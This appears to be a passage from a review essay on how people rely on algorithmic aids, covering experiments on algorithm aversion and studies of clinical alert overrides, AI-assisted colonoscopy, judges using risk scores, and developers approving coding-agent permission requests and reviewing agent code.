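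Experience may predict how much people rely on an aid better than it predicts how much they benefit from it. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, for example, more experienced pathologists gave less weight to the AI. But an expert who relies less on an aid rejects some of its good advice as well as some of its bad advice, and whether this helps overall depends on how often she is right when they disagree.

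### Confidence, and whether it is justified

Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, measured unusually many traits alongside behaviour. They asked 216 people in the UK to judge whether patients had heart disease and whether home teams had won football matches. Participants answered and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was. The AI was right in 62% of the 2,669 disagreements, but participants switched to its answer in 45%.

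| Difference | Change in chance of switching (percentage points) | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points more confident in the first answer (0 to 100) | −4.9 | Yes |
| 10 years older | −3.6 | Yes |
| 1 point more open to experience (1 to 5) | About −4 | Yes |
| 1 point more conscientious (1 to 5) | About +4 | No |
| 1 point more neurotic (1 to 5) | Less than 1 either way | No |
| 1 point more positive about AI (1 to 5) | About +4 | No |
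| 1 point more negative about AI (1 to 5) | Less than 1 either way | No |

The result for confidence is the clearest of these, and Lee and Moray's theory predicts it. But participants rated their confidence for each answer, so the result combines differences between people with changes in each person's confidence from one answer to the next. An interface could respond to those changes, whereas a manager choosing staff would need to know how people differ.

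The results for age and openness are less secure. Kornowicz and Thommes tested 12 personal characteristics, including attitudes to risk and loss, and only age and openness were significant. If the tests were independent and none of the characteristics mattered, two or more would still be significant about 12% of the time.

The questionnaires did not explain most of the variation in how readily people switched. Large differences remained even after the researchers accounted for everything they measured. By a rough calculation from their model, someone one standard deviation above average in this unexplained tendency to switch would do so in about 70% of disagreements, and someone one standard deviation below average in about 20%.

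Knowing one's own accuracy may matter more than being confident. Suppose two doctors are each right 70% of the time on a type of case and the aid is right 80% of the time. The doctor who thinks she is right 90% of the time will keep overruling the aid, while the one who knows her true accuracy will usually defer to it. In an experiment by Andrew Caplin and colleagues (2024), people with accurate beliefs about their own ability gained more from AI than equally able people without them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Daniel Martin that found the same among radiologists. Unlike seniority, accurate self-knowledge could perhaps be taught, and an employer could try to do so by showing people their own scores.

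### Thinking style, memory and personality

People who enjoy effortful thinking, described as high in "need for cognition", were less affected by a chatbot's errors in Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiments. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested screens that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by making them wait for it or ask for it. These screens reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but they helped people high in need for cognition more than others.

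Working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds, seems to matter when the aid fails. Ericka Rovira, Richard Pak and Anne McLaughlin (2017) varied how much of a decision an aid took over. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid took over more, especially to people with lower working memory, who also trusted the automation more. The attentional account would predict this, because checking an aid means holding its answer in mind while comparing it with other evidence. People with less working memory may find this too demanding and accept the aid's answer.

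James Szalma and Grant Taylor (2011) measured the "Big Five" personality traits (neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness) in 161 students. The students looked for threats on two or four displays from a simulated ground vehicle, with automation that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. The number of displays affected the results most. More neurotic students performed worse in some conditions, and they generally felt more stress and reported a higher workload. The effects of the traits usually depended on the task, and some reversed between conditions.

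A study with five traits, four combinations of task and automation, and many outcomes will produce some significant results by chance. Still, the effects of personality could plausibly depend on the task. An anxious person might check an aid carefully when she has two displays but give up checking when she has four. If so, a personality test would have to be validated again for each job, and perhaps for each level of workload within it.

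### Trust in machines and the threshold for acting on it

Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen (2008) asked 255 students to look for weapons in X-rays of luggage with an automated aid. Differences in how the students perceived the aid explained 52% of the variation in their trust, beyond what the aid's actual characteristics explained. This is a large effect, but it concerns perceptions of an aid the students had used. A general disposition to trust machines, measured beforehand, is a less direct guide to behaviour.

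*Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways that people who expect machines to be perfect could react to an error. Some may discount it because it doesn't fit their expectation. Others abandon the expectation after the first error and become more suspicious than if they had expected mistakes all along.

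Their experiment separated what people expect of an algorithm from how much they demand of it. Online participants played four investment games, two with a human fund manager and two with an algorithm. In each of 24 rounds they forecast the fund's return and then decided whether to invest. The researchers matched the funds so that humans and algorithms earned almost identical returns.

Fenneman and colleagues found that the returns people forecast and the minimum return they required each helped to predict how willing they were to invest with algorithms compared with humans. Two people who both forecast a 1% return can still act differently if one invests whenever she expects a profit and the other requires 2%. Forecasts and thresholds were unrelated, so someone who expected high returns from algorithms could still require a high return before investing with one. Researchers who measure only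 how much people trust a system could easily confuse the two.

The order of the games mattered as well. Participants who met an algorithm first demanded less of algorithms later and invested with them more.

### What one early error can do

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested the effect of experience by randomly assigning it. In their first experiment, 361 people forecast how well business students had done, using details from the students' applications. Some people saw how 15 of a statistical model's forecasts turned out, some saw how 15 of their own did, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay.

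| Average confidence, 1 to 5 | Saw neither | Saw own results | Saw model's results | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| In their own forecasts | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |

People who had seen the model's results had less confidence in it and chose it less often. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the model's forecasts were off by an average of 23 places out of 100. But people's own forecasts were off by about 27 places, and seeing those errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

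Across five experiments, 83% of people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments with a comparison group, even those who saw the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen its results. The correlation between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model, calculated from the published tests, ranged from 0.12 to 0.38.

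Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who saw a model's results with people who didn't. They did not compare an early failure with an early success, the difference that would make two otherwise identical users diverge. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) comes closer, because its participants received advice and feedback repeatedly. They played rock–paper–scissors with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. In each round they made a choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and either kept their choice or switched. They then learned how both options would have turned out.

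Early errors by the algorithm made people rely on it less later, and early successes made them rely on it more. Rejecting advice made people more likely to reject it again, whatever the result, while the effect of accepting it depended on how the advice turned out. People familiar with algorithms relied on this one more, and familiarity also affected how people responded to results.

A simple model shows how two identical people could come to judge the same aid differently. Suppose both start as if they had seen the aid give seven right answers out of ten, and both stop using it if their estimate of its accuracy falls below 60%. The aid is actually right 80% of the time. The first person sees two wrong answers, so her estimate falls to 7 out of 12, or 58%, and she stops using it. The second sees two right answers, so his estimate rises to 9 out of 12, or 75%. After 20 more answers, 16 of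 them right, his estimate is 78%, and he could see several errors in a row without giving up on the aid. If the first person no longer looks at the aid's answers, she won't learn that the two early errors were bad luck.

About 4% of users would see this aid make errors in both of their first two cases. In an office of 100 identical people, about four would become committed sceptics after those two cases, and a psychologist might later look for a personal trait to explain a difference that arose by chance.

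The rock–paper–scissors players, though, saw what the rejected advice would have earned them and still tended to keep rejecting it, so missing information can't explain everything. Habit is one possible reason, and Lee and Moray's formula includes a term for it. Another is that people who have overruled an algorithm want to keep believing they were right.

An early error can also be useful. The life-support students who encountered one kept checking the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly even after their trust had recovered. They could look up the evidence before deciding whether to accept a diagnosis. The rock–paper–scissors players could only accept or reject the advice, because they had no way to check an opponent's next move.

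### Choosing people or adapting the interface

No trait measured so far predicts reliance well enough to justify choosing staff by it. Suppose a trait correlated at 0.2 with resistance to wrong advice. If a hospital hired only people from the top half on that trait, about 56% of them would be in the top half for resistance, compared with 50% if it ignored the trait. Even a correlation of 0.5 would raise the share only to 67%. The hospital would also reject many good candidates, and a test that favoured the young or the sceptical could be unfair or illegal.

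Reliance is also the wrong thing to test for, because employers want people who can tell good advice from bad. Working memory and accurate self-knowledge are therefore more promising, but neither has nearly enough evidence behind it to justify a selection test.

Adapting an interface is easier to justify, because a mistake does less harm and a designer can reverse it. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues propose measures for fitting medical aids to different users and apply them to four studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. The measures start from what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, instead of counting agreement. Clinicians' decisions agreed with the AI's up to 81% of the time, but the AI's influence varied a great deal between the studies.

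For MRI scans, the index of "self-anchoring" was 6.94. This index compares the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice with the odds of accepting the correction. It would be about 7 if, in 1,000 decisions, clinicians kept a wrong answer 60 times and accepted a correction nine times. That is a serious problem, and a high agreement rate could hide it. But the index describes how a group of people behaved with a particular aid on a particular set of scans, and it might be different for an individual with a new aid. To test whether fitted interfaces work, researchers would have to assign clinicians at random to a fitted or a standard interface and compare their accuracy on new cases.

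Users' preferences about how an AI is designed are a poor guide to how much they will rely on it. When Kornowicz and Thommes let people choose how their AI's inputs had been selected, 48% wanted experts and an algorithm to select them jointly, and only 20% wanted an algorithm alone. Yet people relied equally on the AI whichever method they chose or received.

Past behaviour is probably a better basis for adapting AI help to each person than preferences or personality. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, in which people prescribed medicine to aliens, how much participants over-relied on the AI was a key predictor of how they used different kinds of help. A system could measure over-reliance by planting wrong recommendations, but 20 of them would give only a rough estimate. If someone accepted half, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

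The radiologist studies suggest adapting the use of AI predictions to the case before adapting it to the person. CheXpert's predictions helped when they gave a finding a very low probability and did harm when the probability was intermediate. The system produces a probability for every X-ray, so adapting to the case doesn't require testing radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Showing radiologists the predictions would be worthwhile much more often if they learned to combine them properly with their own judgement.

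## Records and surveys from workplaces

Most participants in the experiments reviewed algorithmic recommendations for a few hours at most, and many had little at stake. People in hospitals and software companies review them every working day, and the software logs their responses. These logs cover far more decisions than any experiment, but they rarely show which recommendations were right. Busy periods also differ from quiet ones in more ways than workload, which makes the effect of workload hard to isolate.

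### Alerts in the clinic

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and medical record systems remind them about overdue tests and vaccines. Doctors reject, or "override", most of these alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a review that put the override rate between 49% and 96%.

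When clinicians ignore alerts, people usually blame *alert fatigue*, a term that covers two ideas. One is overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert as they get used to it. Cutting the number of alerts should help with overload, while changing how an alert looks should help with desensitisation.

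Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug warnings a year, and accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. The table shows how acceptance of reminders differed between clinicians, after statistical adjustment.

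| Difference between clinicians | Relative change in reminders accepted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more patient visits a year | +1% | 0% to +2% |
| One more reminder per visit | −30% | −40% to −18% |
| 5 percentage points more repeats among the reminders | −10% | −14% to −5% |

About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year.

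The 30% drop in acceptance may reflect limited time rather than carelessness. The median clinician saw 3.2 reminders per visit. If she had time to act on only a fixed number of them, one more reminder would lower her acceptance rate by 24%, which is well within the margin of error of the 30% estimate. In either case, the extra reminder led to no additional actions. At 20% acceptance, 3.2 reminders lead to 0.64 actions per visit, and at 14%, 4.2 reminders lead to 0.59.

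Ancker and colleagues found no clear effect of overall workload, but they measured it by annual visits, which are a poor measure of how busy someone is. A part-time doctor with a packed waiting room has few visits a year. The study also had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so its result does not contradict the experiments in which hurried people relied on aids differently.

The main confounder is how sick the patients are, because sicker patients set off more reminders and leave less time to deal with each one. The researchers adjusted for the number of conditions patients had, but that number is a rough measure of how hard a visit is.

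Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That one was a flu vaccine reminder for people over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to settle the matter, and the paper cites an experiment that found the opposite, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

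### When overriding is reasonable

An override rate, like an agreement rate, doesn't show whether people rejected the recommendations they should have rejected. If a doctor receives 1,000 drug warnings and only 50 call for a change of prescription, she should override the other 950, a rate of 95%.

Rejecting warnings unread can make sense. If one warning in 200 is useful, and missing a useful one does 100 units of harm, then reading a warning prevents at most half a unit of harm on average. If each interruption does more harm than that, a doctor should dismiss the warnings unread, and the fault lies with whoever set the software to warn so often.

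In Ancker and colleagues' records, clinicians who overrode a drug warning the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats. If a patient has taken two drugs together for a year without trouble, a third warning about the combination adds little. But some repeats could still have mattered, for instance if the patient's kidneys had got worse in the meantime. The researchers couldn't review over a million alerts by hand, so they don't know how many overrides were mistakes.

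Differences between professions are hard to interpret. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug warnings and doctors 0.2%, but the nurse practitioners may have caught more real problems or accepted more false alarms.

Override rates can also fall without people paying more attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that switched off irrelevant drug warnings, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Suppose the pharmacists had been accepting 70 warnings in every 1,000, and the hospital removed 500 that they always rejected. They would then accept 70 of the remaining 500, an override rate of 86%, without having changed their behaviour. The change would still be worthwhile because it would spare them 500 interruptions.

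*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients on hospital wards, included 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have signalled a patient getting worse, or turned them off. Wards with many alarms may also have sicker patients or fewer nurses, so the alarms may not be the only reason for missed warnings.

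Override rates can be high even when staff don't feel tired. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another reason. But some said useless alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on them. These accounts come from interviews, and people who agree to be interviewed about alerts may have stronger feelings about them than their colleagues do.

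### Early and late in the day

Hospital timetables create a rough natural experiment, because the same doctors do the same job when fresh and when tired. Researchers have studied this most directly in colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for *adenomas*, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

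Three studies compared detection at different times of day with and without AI, and got three different results.

| Examinations in which doctors found an adenoma | No AI, earlier | No AI, later | AI, earlier | AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, all AI systems | 13.7% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| Wuhan, AI that marks growths | 13.7% | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Montreal | 39.4% | 40.9% | 49.9% | 39.9% |
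| Denmark | 46.7% | 46.3% | 57.7% | 61.9% |

The Wuhan figures come from *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a reanalysis of two randomised trials with 1,780 patients. "Later" means roughly the last two hours of the morning or afternoon. Detection more than halved in those hours without AI but hardly changed with it, and the researchers concluded that AI could remove the decline.

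That conclusion depends on which AI the doctors used. One system marked suspected growths, while another warned doctors when they withdrew the camera too fast or missed part of the bowel wall. Detection still fell by ten percentage points with the marking system alone, though with so few cases the fall could be due to chance. It did not fall when doctors used the speed monitor, with or without the marking system. This makes sense if tired doctors hurry, because software cannot mark a growth that the camera never shows. The monitor may have helped by keeping doctors thorough rather than by giving them a recommendation to accept or reject.

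The trials randomly chose which patients were examined with AI, but not the time of day they were examined. Screening made up 64% of the earlier examinations and 56% of the later ones, and the patients examined later were slightly younger. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but others may remain.

A study in Montreal found the reverse pattern. *COMPUTER-AIDED COLONOSCOPY ALERT FATIGUE AND ITS EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) compared each doctor's first three examinations of the day with the fourth to seventh. Detection with AI started ten points higher than detection without it, but fell to the same level in the later examinations, while detection without AI stayed level. The researchers suggest that doctors grew tired of the alerts.

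This evidence is weaker than it looks. A drop this large in the AI's benefit would occur by chance about 6% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals. Only doctors with long lists do a fourth examination, so the later examinations may also involve different doctors and patients. A detection rate also can't show whether doctors ignored the AI's correct marks, as they would if they had alert fatigue.

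Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found no effect of time of day at four Danish centres, which alternated two weeks with AI and two weeks without. Among 795 patients, AI improved detection both before and after noon. But noon is a crude way to separate rested doctors from tired ones, since a doctor who starts work at one o'clock is fresh in the afternoon.

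Differences in shifts could explain much of this conflict. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who worked all day found adenomas in 26.1% of morning examinations and 21.0% of afternoon ones. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* reports that other studies have found no such decline when doctors work half-day blocks. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis* notes that some doctors work better later in the day. If those doctors choose afternoon shifts, a comparison of mornings and afternoons will hide the effect of fatigue on everyone else.

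Lu and colleagues also cite research in which radiologists missed more and raised more false alarms later in the day. These findings concern radiologists' own reading, so they do not show whether tired radiologists rely more on AI. Case mix is a serious confounder, since scans done at night are more often emergencies.

Lu and colleagues cite a small study of laboratory staff who screen cervical samples as evidence that people detect fewer abnormal samples later in the day. A computer system chose which parts of each slide the staff should look at, so they were reviewing a machine's suggestions throughout their shift. But a lower detection rate could also mean that the later slides contained fewer abnormalities.

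### Judges who disagree with a risk score

Courts provide another kind of record, because some judges see a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending before sentencing. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened after Virginia introduced such a score. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) summarises their finding that judges at first changed their sentences in response to the score but relied on it less over time.

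Fatigue or distrust might explain the change, but so might a difference in aims. Young people reoffend more, so a score that predicts reoffending tends to recommend harsher treatment for them. According to the summary, following it strictly would have given them relatively longer sentences. Judges were lenient towards young defendants despite the score, which fits a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy.

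Such leniency can be consistent with careful judgement. The judge in the earlier example thought a harmful release was four times as bad as needless jail, so she jailed anyone whose risk was above 20%. If she also thinks needless jail does twice as much harm to a 19-year-old as to an older defendant, her threshold for him is 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. At a risk of 30%, she would jail the older defendant and release the younger one. A log that counted only departures from the score would record the release as under-reliance.

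This is an interpretation, because the Virginia study didn't measure how bad judges thought each mistake was. Judges also see things the score leaves out, such as remorse, and the cases or the judges may have changed over the years.

Designers have to make the same judgement about how bad each kind of error is when they build a tool. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments* (2021) describes an algorithm for decisions about release after a first court hearing. Its designers treated a missed violent crime as eight times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio implies flagging anyone whose risk of violence is above one in nine. In test data on white offenders, the algorithm produced 11,246 false alarms and 1,527 misses.

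A magistrate who thinks a missed crime is only twice as bad as a false alarm would set her threshold at a one-in-three chance of a crime. She would therefore reject the algorithm's warnings about anyone whose risk falls between its lower threshold and hers. More sleep or more training in how to use the tool would not change her mind.

### Permission requests from coding agents

The newest records come from software development, where developers use *coding agents*, AI systems that write and change programs by themselves. Many agents need permission before they run a command or open a file, so a developer may face dozens of requests in an afternoon.

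Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for the same product.

A 97% approval rate is not evidence of carelessness by itself. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users did reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, but a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a routine command does.

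Anthropic therefore ran a better test. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

This is the most direct evidence that approval of bad requests rises with the number of requests, but the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, in which case the fall would partly reflect who was left. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. That check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but the comparison omits how many safe commands the check and the testers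 each blocked, so the check may partly have been stricter rather than better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

Developers report similar behaviour. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those surveyed said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved them by default. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Skimming the rest could be a sensible use of limited attention, provided that dangerous requests are easy to recognise.

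Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who review their agents' code carefully do not necessarily review their agents' actions carefully. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

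Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were not more careful. Of this group, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of such problems. Heavy users probably hear about more problems and also approve more requests. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but heavy users may differ in other ways, such as the kind of work they do. The sample is also unusual, since the researchers discarded 380 of 583 responses, mostly because people had answered too fast.

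The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. People who distrust the agent are less likely to become experienced users, which would account for some of the difference.

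### Reviewing finished code

Reviewing a finished piece of code can take an hour, much longer than the second it takes to approve a command. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. It compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half.

| | First half | Second half |
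|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median wait for a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Comments on the code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

The researchers think that habit explains the change better than justified trust does, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. This argument is weak because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and nobody measured whether their code improved. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many faults later turned up in the approved code.

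The longer waits suggest that reviewers had a growing backlog, which allows a rough test of whether a backlog makes reviewers approve code more readily. The average correlation between waiting time and approval was only 0.08 and was not statistically significant. Waiting time is an imperfect measure of backlog, though, because a reviewer may leave a request overnight for many other reasons.

### Why doctors reject and developers approve

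As requests increased, the New York clinicians accepted fewer and Anthropic's testers accepted more. Both groups may have been choosing whatever let them get on with their work, which meant dismissing alerts for the clinicians and approving requests for the testers. The experiments on time pressure fit this explanation, since hurried people tended towards the easiest answer.

If that is right, heavy demand makes reviewers rely too little on the algorithm in one workplace and too much in the other, and a designer could reverse either effect by changing what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Nobody has tested this by giving the same people the same requests with different defaults.

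However, experience would have the same effect as fatigue. Most drug warnings turn out not to matter and most commands turn out to be safe, so doctors can learn to dismiss warnings and developers can learn to approve commands. Ordinary logs can't show whether experience or fatigue is the cause, because both lead to the same clicks. Researchers can at least plant a dangerous command to test whether developers in the habit of approving commands will catch it.

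### What workers say

Surveys can capture how the work feels, which logs leave out. In the survey by Bedard and colleagues, US workers who did a lot of AI oversight reported trouble concentrating, slower decisions and headaches. These symptoms were associated with more errors and a stronger wish to leave the job. Workers who used AI to replace routine tasks reported less burnout. Whether AI tires or relieves workers may therefore depend on whether it adds oversight or removes routine tasks.

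The errors reported in that survey are a reason to take the strain seriously, but they don't show that overseeing AI made anyone's judgement worse. Demanding jobs may involve both more AI oversight and more chances to make mistakes. People who feel exhausted may also remember more of their errors or judge their work more harshly.

Of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' study, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload. But 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding, and about half of all the developers reported both. Reading code they had not written was the task they most often found demanding. A single question about workload would not have shown this, because it would have combined the effort of writing code, which had fallen, with the effort of checking it.

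Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States, whose work is highly stressful. Ambulance crews depend on each member knowing what the others are seeing and doing, and the interviewees worried that AI would disrupt this. They also doubted that it would be reliable or take into account the circumstances of a call, and they feared for their privacy, legal position and professional independence. Some said that under pressure they get tunnel vision and fall back on their training.

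AI is still uncommon in ambulances, so these are mostly expectations about tools the crews have not used. Such expectations can be a poor guide to behaviour. The radiologists, for example, rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI but were no less influenced by it. The clinicians who volunteered may also have had stronger opinions than most.

Their accounts of stress have some support from an experiment that measured performance. Hou and colleagues cite a study by LeBlanc and others in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out the well-rehearsed steps on their checklists, so an aid that supplied the checklist would have helped with the part they could already do. But they communicated less well, remembered less about the case and got lower ratings overall.
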